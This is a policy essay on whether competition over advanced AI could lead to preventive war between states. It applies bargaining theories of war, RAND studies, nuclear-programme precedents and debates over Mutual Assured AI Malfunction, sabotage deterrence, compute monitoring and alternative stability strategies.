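War destroys things that both sides value, so they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with a strong country that has an 80% chance of beating a weak one. The weak country could hand over 80% of what is in dispute, and both would avoid the destruction of a war.

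Fearon gave two main reasons why such bargains break down. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one cannot credibly promise to honor the deal once it has grown stronger.

Robert Powell developed the second reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War can break out when power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount. The declining state would accept a fair share of the future, but both states know that the rising state will later be able to demand more. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but what it can give is limited. The declining state does better by fighting now if it expects the shift to take more from it than those concessions and its losses in a war combined.

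Delaney thinks superintelligence would make this problem unusually severe. A country that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but one that dominated everyone else could ignore such penalties. An article in AI Frontiers gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. Delaney points out that the lack of a guarantee, rather than the rival's AI itself, makes the situation intolerable. If the AI's owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, those countries would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

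### A worked example

In a simple example, A and B are equally strong rivals, B seems to have made a breakthrough in AI, and A has to decide whether to attack. Everything they dispute today is worth 1, and everything they will dispute in the future is worth 10. At present, A expects to get half of each. If the breakthrough is real, A expects to get only a tenth of what they will dispute in the future. To avoid an attack, B concedes everything in dispute today.

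A believes the breakthrough is real with probability *q*. If A waits, it gets 1 today. Its future is worth 1 if the breakthrough is real (a tenth of 10) and 5 if it is not (half of 10):

Waiting = 1 + *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 6 − 4*q*

If A attacks, it loses B's concession but keeps the present balance of power. It gets half of today, half of the future, and pays a cost *c*:

Attacking = 0.5 + 5 − *c* = 5.5 − *c*

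Attacking is better when 5.5 − *c* is greater than 6 − 4*q*, which means when

*q* > (0.5 + *c*) ÷ 4

The 0.5 is the part of B's concession that A throws away by attacking. The 4 is what a real breakthrough would cost A.

| Cost of attacking | A attacks if it thinks the breakthrough is more likely than | The same, if the attack has only an even chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
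| 1.5 | 50% | Never |
| 3 | 87.5% | Never |
| 3.5 or more | Never | Never |

If A is certain that the breakthrough is real and attacking costs 0.5, an attack is worth 5 to A. B could match that by conceding everything at stake today, worth 1, and promising A 40% of the future, worth another 4. B would keep 6, more than the 5.5 it could expect if A attacked, before subtracting the damage. A slightly more generous promise would leave both better off than a war. The commitment problem prevents this deal because B, once dominant, can take 90% of the future whatever it promised, so A attacks.

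Each assumption affects the answer:

- **The length of the future.** If the future were worth only twice as much as today, a real breakthrough would cost A just 0.8, and even an attack that cost 0.5 would never pay. An attacker has to believe that AGI brings lasting dominance.
- **The size of the shift.** If A expected its share to fall from a half to 40% instead of a tenth, it would lose 1 and again would never attack at a cost of 0.5.
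- **B's generosity.** Conceding everything today is the most that B can do. If B conceded nothing, A would attack at a probability of 12.5% instead of 25%.
- **Success.** The formula assumes that the attack stops B's programme for good. The last column of the table assumes that it fails half the time and that a failure leaves A's prospects as they were.

The example also treats A as a single calculating leader who must decide now. Real governments argue among themselves, and Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that leaders may refuse sensible deals out of national pride. If A can wait for better evidence without losing its chance to attack, it has another reason to hold off.

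Nuclear weapons affect A's decision through *c*. If A would lose 100 from nuclear retaliation, a 3.5% chance of provoking it would be enough to rule out an attack, however sure A was about the breakthrough.

### Acting on a guess

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, finds that when a military build-up is perfectly visible, the threat of attack deters it and there is peace. A state that can hide its build-up may be tempted to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more often they hit states that were not arming.

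Debs and Monteiro illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In the worked example, A could make the same mistake. When A would lose little by attacking, it attacks if it is just over 25% sure that the threat is real, so it could be wrong almost three times out of four and still think it had decided sensibly.

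AI is easier to hide than most weapons. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but Delaney points out that they cannot show which algorithms run inside it. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models for internal use. Good spies would help, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice an American advance towards superintelligence if it took months or years. A sudden leap could catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks such a leap would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

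In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this period of ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself. She says states that cannot tell what their rivals have are prone to miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety. The theories of war support Kreps's case for openness but not for speed. Powell's declining state fears speed most, because a fast race leaves it less time to find out what is happening or to catch up. Delaney admits that openness can also backfire if it shows a worried government that its fears are justified.

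### What RAND found

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of this question. Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask what it would mean politically. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). Each variable has a counterpart in the worked example.

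| Variable in the RAND study | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The fall in A's share from a half to a tenth |
| How well different kinds of attack would work | The chance that the attack stops B's programme |
| What they would cost | *c* |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | The assumption that a dominant B would take all it could |

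Whether a state would attack also depends on how it expects its rival to use the new power. Britain would presumably not bomb American data centres to stop the United States from reaching AGI, even if it expected AGI to change the balance of power completely, because it does not expect the United States to use that power against it.

According to the study, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they also thought they could avoid a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the pressure to attack falls because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

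Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

The second finding is surprising, because most discussion concerns a desperate state that has fallen behind. The worked example suggests a reason. Suppose B now has AGI and expects 90% of the future, but would fall back to half if A caught up. B would lose 4, as much as A stood to lose before. But B is in a much better position to attack than A was. A would have been attacking a stronger opponent on the basis of rumours. B has an AGI, so it is less uncertain about what one can do, and its AGI may have given it cheaper and more effective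 ways to attack.

If that is right, the country most likely to start such a war is the leader, which is probably the United States at the moment. American debate is more often about the possibility that China would attack first.

The study's main remedy is to spread AI development over several protected data centres, so that no single one is essential and an attack is less likely to work. In the example, halving an attack's chance of success doubles the confidence A needs before it strikes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the whole AI industry and compares it to the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Duplicating facilities costs money and slows down the country that builds them, but unlike most military preparations, it does little to frighten the other side.

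Not all formal models imply a low risk of attack. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China both do best economically by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, the option of striking first, or repeated play makes the situation less stable, even though repeated play often helps cooperation in other games. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists. These results follow from payoffs Root chose, not from measurements of how real leaders value those outcomes.

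### How people reacted in an exercise

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help.

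Participants argued about whether to believe either claim. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

The exercise supports the RAND study's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than the event itself, since participants reacted differently to the same news. It also suggests how a mistake could become dangerous, because the participants most convinced that time was short were the ones who wanted to skip procedures that might catch an error. But the participants played only the American side and faced no real consequences for recommending a bold policy. People who run strategy games about the AI race have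 reported a more violent pattern, in which the losing bloc often uses force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, though those players also faced no real consequences.

### Why the danger may be smaller

Fearon, whose theory underlies the argument that a breakthrough could provoke an attack, doubts that the theory applies to AGI. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a far smaller economy and population than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless without a strong ally. If wealth and better conventional weapons cannot overcome even North Korea's arsenal, an American lead in AGI would not leave China defenseless, and China would not need to risk a war to prevent that lead.

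Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state whose survival is at stake can outbid a stronger one. In the worked example, A's share would therefore not fall to a tenth on the matters it cares about most.

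The argument depends on nuclear forces being able to survive an attack, and most specialists expect that they would for now. It is less reassuring about disputes that matter to both sides but don't threaten either side's survival. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize some territory, and that China could use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan.

Even a real lead would take time to turn into power. An AGI might design a brilliant drone, but people would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. If half of the future had passed before a breakthrough had any effect, A would lose 2 instead of 4, which would double the probability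 in the formula. This objection would be weaker if AI quickly took over its own development, but the factories would still take time to build.

Gradual progress also means there may never be an obvious moment to attack. A state preparing to strike before its rival reaches AGI would have to decide which new model was the dangerous one. If it attacked too early, it would start a war over a model that wasn't dangerous, and if it waited too long, the rival might be able to protect itself. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty can push leaders toward attacking or away from it. Uncertainty makes the danger seem worse, but it also discourages people from taking huge risks to avoid something that may not happen.

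The last obstacle is retaliation. Mueller notes that successful deterrence is common and that wars between states have been rare for 80 years, although states have had plenty of reasons to hate each other. A large missile attack on American data centres could not be anonymous and could lead to nuclear war, so *c* is surely above 3.5 for such an attack.

Deterrence has failed before when leaders saw no acceptable alternative, as Mueller illustrates with Japan, which attacked the much stronger United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Smaller attacks are also harder to deter. A state might hack a training run or bribe an engineer if it believed nobody would find out, because *c* would then look close to zero. Such an attack might achieve little, but it could provoke a response and grow into a war that neither side would have started deliberately. A limited attack is therefore the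 more plausible danger, which is why plans for deliberate sabotage matter.

### Nuclear programmes that states attacked or spared

No state has attacked another to stop it from reaching AGI, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. According to The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up. American leaders decided that the consequences would be too severe.

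| Programme | What its rivals did | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | No |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | No |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack and held back | Yes, a few |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites | No |

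The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s is the most instructive case of restraint. President Kennedy saw a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and in 1963 his envoy in Moscow tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would join or accept action against the programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. Analysts in the State Department argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

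In the example's terms, American officials had come to expect a smaller shift, a less effective attack and a higher cost. Their information was also poor. They had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so bombers sent to the suspected plutonium plant might have destroyed the wrong building. The restraint seems wise in hindsight, because China never used its weapons and an American president visited Beijing within eight years.

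Five years later the Soviet Union faced a similar choice after fighting broke out on its border with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, so this case is the closest match to a decision about AGI, in which the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

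Israel's attack on Iraq was much easier. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad, a single building at a known location. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little in return. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about whether Iraq would have tried as hard without the raid, so the attack may have created part of the danger it was meant to prevent.

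Iran had spread its nuclear work over several sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined with its heaviest conventional bombs. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but the fighting ended within two weeks. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years, though the location of much of Iran's highly enriched uranium remained uncertain. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with aims beyond its nuclear programme.

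These cases are better evidence of what attacks achieve than of how often they happen. Attackers chose targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and even then they usually gained only a delay. An AI programme might recover faster than a nuclear one, because its most important products are knowledge and software, which engineers can copy to another site. But the advanced chips in a large data centre are expensive and hard to replace. A delay could also be worth more in an AI race than it was to Israel in 1981. If a few months decided who would dominate the future, a state might accept a large risk to gain them.

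Comparing AGI to the nuclear bomb may make AGI look safer than it is. Leaders in the 1960s knew roughly what a nuclear bomb could do, and many judged that they could tolerate a rival that had one. Nobody knows what AGI could do, so a leader who feared the worst would have no experience to weigh against that fear.

### What Washington and Beijing believe

The likelihood of an attack depends more on who leaders believe is ahead in AI than on who is actually ahead. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI executives assume that the United States leads and can stay ahead. According to most accounts of official Chinese thinking, experts there do not believe a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also think that openly available models, though less powerful,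 could win China influence around the world.

If these accounts are accurate, neither government currently has the beliefs that would lead to an attack. The United States sees no rival about to overtake it, and China does not think that being somewhat behind will be fatal. China may even prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and try to apply them better, which Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy. An attack would then destroy the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

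The evidence is limited. It comes largely from what Chinese experts write, and China's leaders may think differently in private or have reasons to appear calm. AI has nevertheless reached the highest level of diplomacy, as one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

Beliefs could also change quickly. Mazarr thinks that crossing a single, unmistakable threshold on the way to superintelligence could force one or both sides to consider that they might face strategic defeat. The shock might be greater in Washington, because American leaders are used to being ahead, while Chinese leaders have had years to get used to being behind. By one estimate, China trails by only about seven months. An American president suddenly told that China had reached AGI first would face something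 close to Stokes's scenario, with little time to find out whether the report was true.

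## Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could stop any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that raced for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, so it would have less reason to race. Hacking the project's data centres would be less dangerous than bombing them.

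According to the argument, other states would want to stop a rival's superintelligence project even if the rival had no hostile plans. A rival that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the AI itself could threaten every country, including the rival's allies.

### A ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in order of severity:

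1. Spies collect details of the rival's AI project.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly damage it, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They also present MAIM as the situation the leading AI powers are already in. The first of the two parts of this claim is that states can sabotage each other's AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support this by noting that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be buried easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of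 advanced chips for months or years.

MAIM also assumes that states would carry out the sabotage, and so far there is much less evidence for that than for their ability to do it. Chinese experts don't seem to expect AI to bring a sudden strategic defeat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that governments regard training an AI as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as far outside it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change once officials understand the stakes.

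Since even a justified attack could start a war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep MAIM stable. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, so that rivals would not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked. Later, they might allow inspections, with AI doing some of the checking.

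### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the rival has superintelligence |
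| How visible the trigger is | Satellites detect missiles within about a minute, with some false alarms | Research advances gradually, often inside private companies |
| What the act achieves | Punishes the attacker but undoes none of the damage | Removes the danger or postpones it |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |

The threat of sabotage is in one respect more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because disabling a threatening AI project benefits a leader immediately, while retaliating after a nuclear attack achieves little. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call MAIM a form of pre-emption (though most of the attacks would be preventive) and compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging than they intend, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the 2025 attacks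 delayed its programme by two years at most.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, certainty about who the attacker is, and a shared understanding of the rules. It may also lack the other three: a retaliatory force that survives, a strike that reliably works, and a weapon that cannot escape its owner's control.

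Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation, and that sabotage can discourage a company even if nobody knows who carried it out. They add that MAD lasted for decades although its assumptions were often shaky, while MAIM would only have to work for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify. They answer the points about attribution and surviving forces, but not those about visibility and red lines. Those points matter for any kind of deterrence, because a state can only avoid provoking an attack if it has some idea of what would provoke one.

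Mazarr, the RAND analyst, makes the more basic objection that the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to do so.

### What a data centre reveals

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or its spies might miss a powerful new design for AI models, and it would act too late. The essay cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than its American competitors and credited better algorithms for part of its success.

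The essay gives three other reasons to expect mistakes:

- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- At least a dozen American companies develop advanced AI, many of them at several sites. China has several such companies too, and they are harder for foreign spies to penetrate.
- The spying needed to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, and a government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information about how far it has got.

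Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if no one had named the policy. But a government that has already prepared sabotage can act sooner on a false report, and the threat gives its rival another reason to hide its AI work. MAIM's stabilising measures would have to outweigh both effects.

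Hendrycks and colleagues called computing power the "most robust tracker" of AI capabilities. That claim looks weaker now that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms contributed most of the recent gains in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and outsiders usually overestimated the number.

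Better algorithms could make AI training harder for an intelligence agency to detect. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training. A site with 100,000 such chips would complete 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need 290 days, which is slow but feasible, and it would be much harder to pick out among ordinary data centres. If better algorithms then cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of ten, the smaller site could also finish in 29 days, with no change visible by satellite.

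In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models does not rule out the largest ones having used more. Besides training runs, researchers need a great deal of computing power for experiments, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

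A state can therefore still learn something about a rival's long-term potential from its data centres. A country with very few will probably struggle to lead for long. But a huge data centre may be serving customers, and a modest one may be training a model that outsiders thought impossible at that size. An intelligence agency would need people or software inside the company to find out what a data centre is being used for.

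### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney think a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, with no single model or data centre equivalent to a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold and propose a more specific one, an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They distinguish this from present research, in which people use AI as an assistant.

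Outsiders might not recognise a recursion in time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take months or years according to most forecasts, and that states could choose an earlier threshold for acting if they had enough information about each other's projects.

That information is hard to interpret, even with close access to a company. The evaluation group METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

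Outside readers also soon disagreed about the cause of the acceleration. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below 50%, arguing that the company would also have bought more computing power for research. If people with a company's cooperation can't agree on how much AI is speeding up its work, foreign spies are unlikely to know when AI has gone from assisting with that work to fully automating it.

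Publishing more would help, but companies have reasons not to. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Since September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has proposed that AI developers publish figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides up its computing power. A rival government would learn something from such figures, but it would have to trust a company that might be close to the threshold and have strong reasons to hide it.

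Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. The example works because a foreign government can stay well away from the line by not attacking the power grid. It is harder for an AI company to stay away from a recursion, because ordinary progress leads towards one and the company may fall behind its competitors if it stops.

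### What a delay would gain

Sabotage might only slow a rival down. Engineers can repair or replace a data centre, move a training run elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it may as well carry on.

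Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to a state and winning the race is worth 10. Sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and a sabotaged state loses an extra amount *L*, such as the cost of destroyed equipment. Carrying on is then worth

10 × (1 − *s*) − *L* × *s*

and the state should stop only when this is below 0, which means when *s* is greater than 10 ÷ (10 + *L*).

| Extra loss from sabotage | The state stops only if the chance of successful sabotage is above |
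|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |

The first row gives the RAND objection. The others show a problem with the ladder, since mild attacks are the safest to carry out but deter least. To stop a determined state, the threat would have to include something much worse than a ruined training run, and that would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. The threatened state would spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose a less alarming way to develop AI and avoid a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that warnings don't deter it.

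A short delay can also matter a lot if the race is close. If the American lead over China is only about seven months, an attack that set American companies back six months would remove most of it. Stealing a model could also narrow the gap, without destroying anything. But a six-month delay would achieve little against a rival that was three years ahead, which is when fear of domination would be greatest.

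The length of a delay would depend partly on who does the research. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. If an attacker destroyed half of a project's research computing and its researchers kept working, progress would fall by about 27%. If AI did all the research, losing half of the computing would also halve the labour, and progress would fall by 50%. The formula is simple, but it suggests that a fully automated project would be more vulnerable to attacks on its data centres than one run by people.

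### Whether sabotage could stay limited

The target of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If Washington expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter it.

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the more severe threats. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. In the RAND commentary, he and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's research obsessively and probably misread it.

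Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the attempt to gain superintelligence and regard sabotage as self-defence. They argue that a ladder of small steps reduces the danger because it gives both sides time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. They also think some states might otherwise skip the small steps. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

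Gradual sabotage would be safer than starting with missiles, but only if the target can tell how far the sabotage has escalated. A data centre may support hospitals, banks and military planning as well as AI research. If one failed during a crisis over Taiwan, an officer would have to consider that a wider attack had begun, as they might after losing a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Remote, specialised data centres would reduce this risk, but companies would lose some of the convenience of using one site for everything.

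Delaney tried to quantify the whole argument in an article for the think tank IAPS, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

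Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay is the product of the first two, or 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China's attacks work and the United States then gives up the race. Neither figure includes cases in which the threat alone works and China never attacks, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. The probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and raising each to 80% would double the final result, but they are still useful for showing how many separate things have to go right.

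### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium, and Frelinger and Mueller propose another called AGI Rideout. All three analysts have written for RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr co-wrote its commentary on MAIM. Both alternatives would make attacking AI projects less useful to the attacker, whereas MAIM depends on such attacks being possible.

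| Strategy | What a state could do without a treaty | What would have to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Spy on rivals, prepare sabotage, explain what would provoke it and leave its own AI projects exposed | Rivals believe the threat, spies can recognise the danger, and sabotage works without starting a war |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Promise not to attack, improve intelligence, keep up in AI, and protect its AI industry and society | AI progress is gradual, no rival gets far ahead, and rivals believe at least part of the promise |
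| AGI Rideout | Protect its AI industry and develop answers to rivals' AI-enabled weapons | It has enough time and money, and finds those answers before it needs them |

Of these, MAIM requires the strangest self-restraint. Each state would have to leave its most valuable technology open to its rivals' spies and hackers, even though it would gain by quietly protecting its own projects while its rivals' projects stayed exposed. Delaney suggests that a government favouring MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. The government would struggle to defend that policy to voters if a criminal group stole a model.

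Mazarr argues from his forecast that AI will progress gradually and unevenly, with no single advance letting one side impose its will. The dangers would come from many separate incidents, such as a model escaping its owner's control and causing harm, or terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Bombing another country's data centres would not help with most of these.

His plan has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and could work together against dangers both fear. Each would gather better intelligence about the other's AI and about accidents and misuse. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage, by dispersing and hiding equipment, strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and preparing people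 to carry on during a disruption.

Washington could begin all of this alone, and Mazarr admits that promises would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little. The parts also partly conflict, since each country would try to see more of its rival's AI programme while hiding more of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret and heavily protected race would cause the panic that MAIM is meant to prevent. If a sudden breakthrough put one country far ahead, dispersed data centres would help the other keep its AI programme running but would not close the gap, so the country that was behind would have to rely on its nuclear forces.

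AGI Rideout makes fewer assumptions about how fast AI will advance. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as rivals introduced them. Of the three strategies, this one needs the least cooperation, because rivals don't have to believe a promise or accept a red line. Its weak point is the countermeasures, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon that an AI has yet to invent.

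Protecting AI projects could also change which attacks a rival considers. Delaney points out that if cyberattacks remain effective, a frightened state is less likely to resort to missiles. Better cybersecurity without better physical protection would block a rival's milder options and leave the most dangerous ones. A government that chose resilience would therefore do better to disperse its data centres as it secured its networks, and to start while its rivals still believed they had time.

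## What talks between governments can and cannot do

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI relevant to war. In November 2024, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, according to an American official, they agreed that humans should be involved in every major military action. All three are political statements, which either side could abandon without breaking a treaty.

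### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks concerned military uses, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

That September, about 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of them adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not.

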